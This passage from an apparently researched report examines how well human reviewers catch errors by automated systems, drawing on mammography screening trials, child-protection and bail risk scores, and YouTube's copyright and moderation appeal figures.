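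*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises early experiments on having a second person monitor automation, which had discouraging results. In two aviation studies, one by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected that each crew member had checked less, but they had not measured checking. Cymek measured it in 2018, in a simulated chemical plant where participants could cross-check an automated system's decisions. People with a partner checked less than people working alone, and the two partners' combined checks did not significantly exceed those of one person.

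Those pairs worked at the same time, but in an approval chain the second person usually comes after the first. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested this arrangement without AI. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 believed they were the first inspector of a pair, and about 20 believed they were the second.

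In the first experiment, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' work. In the other, they saw marks they believed were their partner's. Cymek had scripted these marks to be perfect for the first three quarters of the images and to miss all nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found, of nine per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
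| Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter, of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The blind inspectors showed no sign of loafing. Together they found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people who had each worked alone. Second inspectors who could see marks spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors and hardly ever raised a false alarm. These second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time spent or targets found. With about 20 people in each group, however, a moderate drop in effort could easily have gone unnoticed.

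Other experiments that Cymek reviews found a clearer effect. When participants had several tasks to do at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked substantially less, while those who did not see them showed no such drop. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable colleague, but not after an unreliable one. Checking less after a reliable colleague is usually sensible, but it fails when that colleague is tired and makes errors that the second reader is there to catch.

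An organisation can arrange a second review in two ways. In blind, independent review, the second person receives the same case without the first verdict and records her own, and someone else settles any disagreement. Germany's breast screening programme works roughly like this. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may follow. In countersigning, the second person sees the first verdict and confirms or rejects it. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match is closer to independent review.

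Countersigning takes less time, and in Cymek's experiment the second inspector raised few false alarms. It can be suitable for checking whether a colleague followed the procedure. It is the weaker design for catching what the colleague missed, because the second person starts from the first one's answer and may have good reason to trust it.

The pharmacists' review in Shanghai was a weak check because a prescription could be issued without a pharmacist's response or despite her disapproval. When a doctor overrode a warning, the system sent the prescription and the doctor's reason to a pharmacist if one was online. If she did not respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. Tang and colleagues report that pharmacists received 1,384 cases in the year, about 1% of those flagged, and that time ran out in 295 of them. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 prescriptions, but a doctor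 could reject the disapproval by writing down another reason. Doctors did this 60 times, and the hospital issued 58 of those prescriptions.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies that compared double with single checks had not defined an independent check or had not measured whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective, which is a stronger claim than the review made.

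One older comparison did find a benefit from double checks, with nurses making 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses compared with 2.98 under single checks, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. That is one fewer error for roughly every 1,160 doses double-checked, each of which took up a second nurse's time. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

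Perhaps the second nurse achieves little because she often doesn't check independently, or at all. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) points out that a recorded check may have been anything from a separate verification to agreement with what a colleague had just said. Nurses say they skip the check because they are interrupted, have a heavy workload, have no second nurse nearby, or feel it isn't needed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation in which staff prepared opioids in a room with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list, and fewer than half checked the dose.

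The existing studies mostly measure what happens when a hospital tells its nurses to double-check. They don't show how well two independent checks would work if nurses had time to do them. That gap gives a manager little reason for optimism, because she can usually only issue the instruction. She could test how her staff respond to it by planting errors in the first person's verdicts and counting how many the second person approves.

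### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for a graded design comes from a Swedish breast screening trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the program as decision support while reading.

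About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman, about 45% fewer than the two under standard screening. The trial reported a 44.2% reduction in reading workload.

The radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant rise in false positives. An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* treats separately from the later analyses, found a smaller difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

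A procedure that finds more cancers isn't necessarily safe, because single readers might miss others. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that these were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, but the researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse, and the results showed this. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

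Interval cancers are rarer than cancers found at screening, so a 12% drop in them accounts for only a small part of the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Most of the rest would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. The expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm. That is plausible, but none of these results measures deaths.

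The trial also moved second readings to the riskiest examinations and gave radiologists the AI's help while they read, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. Two other prospective studies suggest that both can work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did not see the AI's results. The AI's score alone could send an examination to the consensus conference. One radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in how many women they called back. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* computes an average across the three studies but advises against using it because they addressed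 different questions.

Results from routine practice agree with the trials. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls stayed about the same. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after it introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups or periods may have contributed.

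### What other organisations could copy

In MASAI, the AI determined how many people read each scan, but at least one person read every scan, which is the feature that organisations most often lack. On the invented platform from the first section, the classifier determines whether anyone reads a message at all. The MASAI results support giving the riskiest flags a second moderator and the others only one, but they are not evidence that it is safe to leave unflagged messages unread. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to such evidence, since AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists also read those examinations, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

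The risk score also has to put difficult cases in the right tier. In the retrospective comparison of Transpara's versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which readers had missed or which appeared later. More than half of these would therefore have gone to a single reader. Similarly, a platform using risk tiers would probably send obvious threats to two moderators but many subtle ones to only one.

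MASAI's readers were trained radiologists who could find a cancer without the software. People in this job read hundreds of images a week. A benefits officer who has always worked with a recommendation on her screen may not be able to judge a case without one, so making her the only reviewer of low-risk cases would be riskier.

A screening programme can learn within a few years whether its tiers are in the right place, because biopsies show whether suspicious shadows were cancer and interval cancers reveal at least some of what the readers missed. People who moderate threats rarely find out whether their decisions were right. A benefits agency is in between, since it could reinvestigate a random sample of refusals and approvals. It could also copy the trial itself by randomly assigning cases to one reviewer or two. A platform would have to repeat its measurements, because people who send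 threats, unlike tumours, can adapt to the software.

The easiest feature of MASAI to copy may be that the top score led to a second reading of a woman's images. A false alarm could still mean a recall and an anxious wait, but only after a radiologist had looked at the images. In most tiered systems of intervention, a higher score brings a harsher response. A platform could instead use the score first to decide how many people read a thread, and let those people decide on any suspension.

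## Records from child protection, policing, courts and job centres

Public agencies have used risk scores for years in decisions about families, defendants and people out of work. Their records show how often officials override the software when a mistake could seriously harm someone. But agencies seldom assign cases at random, and they often never learn what would have happened if an official had decided differently.

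### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the child maltreatment hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse. For other reports, mostly about neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. In August 2016 the county gave these staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using county records, such as those on earlier child-protection cases, criminal justice and mental health.

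In the first version, a score of 18 or more for a child's risk of entering foster care made the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the name, staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the order of the steps. A caseworker gathers information, makes a recommendation and only then runs the tool. A supervisor sees both and makes the final decision. Supervisors had reviewed recommendations before 2016 too, so the flag changed the default more than the chain of approval.

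Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault. Database queries were wrongly returning zeros for parts of some families' histories, so staff had seen scores that were too low or, less often, too high. Most were only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores on the screen with the correct ones and looked at what staff had done:

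| Reports, August 2016 to December 2017 | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports marked mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Reports marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Staff therefore overrode 34% of the mandatory flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, a modest difference. They did much better when the score was too low, investigating about twice as many of these reports as others with a similar displayed score. They seem to have been right to do so. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case after visiting for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

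The fault did not affect cases at random, so it was an imperfect experiment. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a second paper with the same main title, found that other facts about a case partly predicted whether its score would be wrong. The families whose scores were too low may have been in more trouble than their correct scores suggested. If so, staff may have reacted to an alarming phone call without noticing that the score was odd. Either way, staff still investigated despite low scores.

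The second paper is less reassuring. Staff seemed to investigate reports with mistaken mandatory flags more often than similar unflagged reports, and to find less reason to act on them. There were only 41 such reports and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is at most a hint of automation bias. It is compatible with the first paper, because staff may have rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated some families they would have left alone without the flag.

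De-Arteaga and colleagues think three things helped the staff. They could listen to the caller and open the original records, which still showed the correct history when the tool had counted zeros. They also had time to look, and many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, which won't be true of people hired since. The first is probably the most important, because it meant reviewers did not share the software's error.

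The county replaced this version of the tool in November 2018, dropping data on public benefits and adding birth records. These studies include no comparable override figures for the newer version.

### Discretion and racial disparity in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. Their first answer was that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the workers. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

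| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, same period (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. That is 58% of the children, well above the share the workers chose, and some of the wider gap may come from investigating more children. Fogliato and colleagues instead kept the number of investigations constant. In their data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, while staff investigated 62% and 53%. Workers still narrowed the gap, but only from 15 percentage points to 9.

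The corrected data reversed another result. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the new one (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it scores workers on predicting foster care and new reports, while the workers are trying to decide whether a child is safe now.

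Interviews suggest how the workers narrowed the gap. According to a summary of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022), one worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. A model that counts every old record will give higher scores to groups that the police have arrested more often. Workers apparently did not set out to correct the model's racial disparity, but ignoring old records would reduce it.

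Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers at the same agency. Whether workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the model's data and how they rated the model's abilities against their own. It also depended on pressure from the organisation to use the tool, and on their awareness that the model predicts events years away while they have to judge the present. Only the first two have much to do with whether a particular score is right, so a worker who agrees because her managers dislike overrides adds nothing to the decision.

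The tool may also have reduced racial disparity in the workers' decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the county's decisions before and after the launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the software sets investigation as the default. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, and the two earlier analyses found little or no change in disparity over a shorter period, so this finding needs an independent check.

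These results involve different comparisons. People with the tool produced less disparity than the tool alone would have, and perhaps less than people had without it. The strongest evidence for the second claim comes from a trial elsewhere, reported by Grimon and Mills in *Better Together?* (2025), that randomly gave child-protection workers access to a risk score. Racial disparities in investigations fell among low-risk children, and according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so did hospital admissions for child injuries. The injury result is more secure than the disparity result because only 4% of the children in contact with that agency were Black. These findings suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation.

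### Spanish police and domestic violence

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines which protective measures the woman receives. Officers can change the level, though by most accounts they may only raise it.

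Officers rarely use this power. An audit by Eticas (2022), an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, found that they kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm.

Professor López-Ossorio, who defends the system, told Australia's ABC News that officers with long experience of it tend to trust its result, and that it reduces bias in officers' judgment.

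The 95% rate alone doesn't show which view is right. We would also need to know how many women at the lower levels were attacked again, and whether officers had seen signs of danger that the questionnaire missed. Eticas could not get this information. It had offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit several times since 2018, but nothing came of the offers, so it reverse engineered the system from outside.

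The audit also reports that only 35% of women knew their risk level. A woman who doesn't know that the police consider her low-risk can't tell them why they are wrong, so officers lose one of the few sources of information that the software lacks. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, but they may not be typical because Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the 95% figure applies to the earlier version.

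### Unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres overrode their software even less. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, the centres used a scoring system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A member of staff interviewed each person at a computer, and each entry earned between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

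Clerks could change the profile, but in the scheme's early years they changed only 0.58% of classifications. Nobody measured how many classifications were wrong. Even if only 5% were wrong and every override was right, the clerks would have corrected only about one error in nine.

A low override rate is better evidence of rubber-stamping here than in Spain, because more is known about the clerks' situation. The EDPS noted that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal, so they could not force a review.

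The official rate may still understate the clerks' influence. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and a clerk who wanted a different profile could have steered the person towards a different answer without it counting as an override. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019 after a human rights challenge.

### Judges and bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had far more independence than Poland's clerks, and they used it. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether he must first pay bail. In June 2011 a law called House Bill 463 required judges to consider a risk score that had previously been optional. According to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a presentation by the economist Alex Albright, the law made release without payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from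 this default without anyone's consent, but they had to give a reason.

In the months after the law changed, the share of defendants released without having to pay rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which cites the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase was gone. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were returning to their old habits. Having to give a reason evidently did little to stop them. Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in 2013, so the decline spans two tools.

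Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in close cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who followed the recommendation. If she releases a man who then commits a robbery, she can point out that she followed the official recommendation.

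This incentive to agree has nothing to do with accuracy, and it could also work in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges were probably protecting themselves more than the public.

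Discretion to depart from the recommendations can also widen or narrow racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's earlier finding that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after the Kentucky law. Judges followed the lenient recommendations more often in whiter counties, and overrode them more often when a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, discretion narrowed the software's racial gap.

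In other courts, much depends on the individual judge. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from a recommendation often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. Pennsylvania judges have had a risk tool for sentencing since 2020, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that they overwhelmingly ignore it. Their behavior would comply with a law that guards only against rubber-stamping, even though the tool has almost no effect.

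### Outcomes that nobody sees

To calculate override accuracy, researchers have to know which overrides were right. In bail cases, they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date if the judge had released him. Researchers call this problem the selective observation of outcomes, and it affects upward and downward overrides differently. A mistaken downward override, where the judge releases somebody against the tool's advice, can be reported in the newspaper, but nobody can show that an upward override, where she detains somebody against its advice, was wrong.

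Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. Judge A releases 800, of whom 80 miss court or commit an offence, and detains the other 200. Based on her records alone, anywhere from zero to 200 of those overrides could be correct.

Now suppose the court assigns cases by lot, so the judges see similar groups, and Judge B releases all 1,000 people in hers. Of these, 110 fail. This implies that about 30 of the 200 people Judge A detained would have failed too, so her override accuracy is 15%. If she had picked 200 people at random, about 22 of them would have failed, so she did slightly better than chance, but she detained about 170 people needlessly. By the test in the theory section, her overrides do more good than harm only if a failure is almost six times as bad as a needless detention.

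No judge releases everyone, so researchers extrapolate from the most lenient judges, and their estimates depend on the method they use. The comparison also works only where courts assign cases to judges close to randomly.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods of this kind and applied them to bail decisions in one US city. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

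Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, and reacted less strongly to striking events. Similarly, staff in Allegheny County could correct scores because they had the caller's account and the original records. A court could in principle let only its best judges override the algorithm. But identifying them would take many cases per judge, and it would be hard to justify to a defendant why some judges may use their discretion and others may not.

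Child-protection records have a similar gap. When staff close a report, they learn of later harm only if somebody reports the family again. An investigation may itself change what happens to the child. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool launched, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an earlier case from 11% to 16%. These increases suggest better choices about whom to investigate, but they don't show how many of the children in closed reports were in danger.

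In Spain, women given a higher risk level get more protection, which may itself prevent an attack. So only an attack on a woman given a low risk level is clear evidence of an error.

### Upward overrides in federal probation

US federal probation officers supervise people after their release from prison or in place of a prison sentence. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) scores each person on 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment, drug use and social contacts, and assigns a risk level that guides how closely the officer supervises them. The officer can override the assigned level by choosing a higher or lower one. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* distinguishes overrides based on the officer's own judgment from those made for reasons set by policy, such as a sex offence, persistent violence or mental health problems.

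The rules let officers raise or lower the risk level a tool assigns, but *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a 2020 study, found that nearly all overrides raised it. The overrides moved many people, especially those convicted of sex offences, into the highest levels of supervision. The resulting levels predicted reoffending less well than the tool's own classification.

The selection problem remains, but it is milder here because everybody in the study was living in the community and could be arrested. Close supervision may prevent offences, which would make a justified override look mistaken. It may also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make an override look justified when it wasn't.

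Weaker prediction doesn't prove that the overrides were unreasonable either. The tool predicts whether a person will offend again, and a new sex offence may be so serious that even a small chance of one justifies close supervision. If that is the reason, though, the agency is judging severity and should record that. Calling the person high-risk confuses severity with likelihood, and it takes officers' time away from people who are more likely to offend.

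Policy overrides also use little knowledge of the individual. An officer who raises every sex offender's level is applying a second, cruder rule to the automated rule's result. The hotline worker who opens a file and finds that the history on her screen is incomplete, by contrast, is using knowledge of the particular case.

The most likely reason for the upward bias is that officials are held responsible for being too lenient more than for being too strict. A probation officer who lowers a man's risk level will have to explain the decision if he attacks somebody. If she raises it needlessly, he has to report more often and she has more work, but nobody opens an inquiry. Bail judges have the same motive, and experience reinforces it because the only mistakes they hear about are those where they were too lenient.

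The bias isn't universal. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where clerical errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly long ones.

### Where discretion helped and where it hurt

| System and date of the figures | How often officials departed from it | What their departures did | What they knew beyond the score |
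|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline, 2016 to 2018 | 34% of mandatory flags | Corrected many low scores; narrowed the tool's racial gap | The call and the original records |
| VioGén, 2022 audit | 5% | Unknown | The woman's account, if she gave one |
| Polish job centres, early years of a scheme that ran from 2014 to 2019 | 0.58% | Unknown | The interview |
| Kentucky bail, 2011 to 2016 | Increasingly often | Reversed much of the rise in release; widened the racial gap | The charge and the defendant's circumstances |
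| Bail in one US city, from 2016 | Frequently | Made decisions worse for 90% of judges, better for 10% | Varied by judge |
| Federal probation, 2020 study | Almost always upwards when they did | Weakened prediction | The person, though policy overrides made little use of this |

Override rates don't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode a third of the mandatory flags and seem to have improved on the tool in some respects. Bail judges also overrode their algorithm often, but most would have done better by following it.

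When overrides helped, officials had evidence that the software lacked or had misread, and time to consider it. But such evidence was not enough on its own. Judges see the defendant and hear the defence lawyer, which should give them an advantage over a score. Yet some of what people notice in a courtroom is misleading, and most judges in the bail study gained nothing from the extra information.

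People seem able to catch some faults in the data without feedback on outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what became of the families, whether or not the county investigated. The screeners still corrected low scores, because a missing record is visible without knowing the outcome. Learning to predict what a person will do next is harder without feedback, and bail judges get it only for the people they release.

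Officials' incentives also varied. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's agreement to close a flagged report, so it was easier to investigate than to close it. Kentucky's judges could decide alone, but they could expect public blame if someone they released committed a crime. In both places, the safer choice for the official was the more severe one for the person affected. Despite this pressure, Allegheny's workers closed a third of the flagged reports.

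None of the agencies tested these explanations separately by changing one factor and holding the others constant. Allegheny County, for instance, could tell a random half of its screeners what investigators found. Those screeners would still hear about a family whose report they had closed only if somebody reported the family again.

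## What appeals reveal about automated moderation and insurance denials

Allegheny's call screeners seldom learned that they had wrongly closed a report. Platforms and insurers get better feedback, because the people they act against usually know about it and can appeal. But people can appeal only after the platform or insurer has acted, and reviewers see only the cases that people appeal.

### What a reversal rate measures

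A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 1% of the users appeal, and 60% of those win. Reviewers then hear 1,000 appeals and restore 600 posts. Even if they decide every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 600 to 99,600, because nobody has looked again at the other 99,000 posts. These three situations all produce the same figures:

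| Wrongful removals | Wronged users who appealed | Other users who appealed | Wrongful removals never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 12% | 0.4% | 4,400 |
| 30,000 (30%) | 2% | 0.6% | 29,400 |
| 60,000 (60%) | 1% | 1% | 59,400 |

The reversal rate matches the error rate among all removals only in the last row, where wronged users appeal no more often than the others. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 60%. It is also probably well above 0.6%, the figure a platform would get if it counted every removal as correct unless an appeal succeeded.

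The reversal rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. If the platform replaces a long form with a single button, more people with hopeless cases will appeal, and the rate may fall even though the classifier is no better. To learn the classifier's error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

### Content ID, from claim to court

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video, and the owner's settings determine whether to block the video, take its advertising income or merely track it. An uploader who objects goes through a graduated procedure, which the company describes in three help pages, YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* and YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*:

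| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software, under the claimant's settings | None | Advertising income, or a blocked video |
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | A rejection or a removal request |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | A removal request |
| Removal request | YouTube, if the request is valid | None stated | Losing the video, and a copyright strike against the channel |
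| Counter-notification | The claimant, who must show evidence of legal action to keep the video down | 10 US working days | A lawsuit; the claimant receives the uploader's legal name and address |

On YouTube, the claimant reviews both the dispute and the appeal, even though it may be earning money from the video. YouTube says this is because it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine whether a use qualifies for an exception such as fair use. As a safeguard, a claimant who wants to persist has to take on more risk and work, first clicking a button, then filing a legal request and finally suing. If the claimant doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, the claim lapses.

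The uploader also risks more at each stage. Losing a dispute may leave her no worse off than the claim did, but if she loses an appeal, her video can be removed and she can receive a strike. A counter-notification requires a statement under penalty of perjury. Someone with a good case but no lawyer may well give up before that stage.

Uploaders dispute few Content ID claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which relays YouTube's latest transparency report, gives 2,502,941,368 claims for the year. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in their favour. Those who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant could proceed only by going to court, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

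Uploaders therefore got rid of about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. According to *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube counts a claim as resolved in the uploader's favour if the claimant releases it or lets it expire. The 8.7 million may therefore include valid claims that claimants didn't think were worth defending.

The digital rights group EFF disagrees with YouTube that the low dispute rate is a sign that errors are rare, arguing that creators find the process confusing and fear losing their channels if they use it. YouTube's figures suggest that uploaders are more likely to object when they have more to lose. When a copyright owner has a video removed through the public web form, the uploader contests it 9.9% of the time, almost twenty times as often as a Content ID claim. Over 90% of Content ID claims only divert advertising income, which many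 uploaders may not mind losing. But the web form also attracts more abuse, so the rate may be higher partly because more of its claims are invalid.

In 2024, uploaders disputed manual copyright claims on YouTube about twice as often as automated ones (1.13% compared with 0.54%), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may be handling the videos that the software could not match, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they are less accurate.

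In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert measured Content ID's errors more directly by privately uploading several thousand videos and recording which ones received claims. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls" and the overall imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system, since major labels used it more effectively than independent ones.

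The test shows that a system can have a dispute rate of half a percent and still make frequent errors on some kinds of video. It doesn't show that 45% of the 2.5 billion claims are mistaken. The 45% is a share of harmless test videos, which the researchers chose, and the share of mistaken claims also depends on how many harmless and infringing videos people upload.

### When YouTube cut human review

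In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's moderators at home. As YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains, the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle, or let the software remove more videos without review. It chose the second. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* gives the removals, MyJoyOnline the appeals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* the reinstatements:

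| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |

Before the change, reviewers reinstated one video for every three appeals they rejected. Afterwards, they reinstated one for every appeal they rejected. If the ratio of wronged uploaders' appeal rate to other uploaders' appeal rate stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrong tripled. An error rate of 10%, for example, would have risen to 25%. The large rise in the reversal rate is evidence that errors became more common, because the share of people appealing hardly changed, but the actual error rate remains unknown.

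Errors increased both because there was less human review and because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Two other changes complicate the comparison. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for removals that no person had checked, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal, and it put more staff on appeals.

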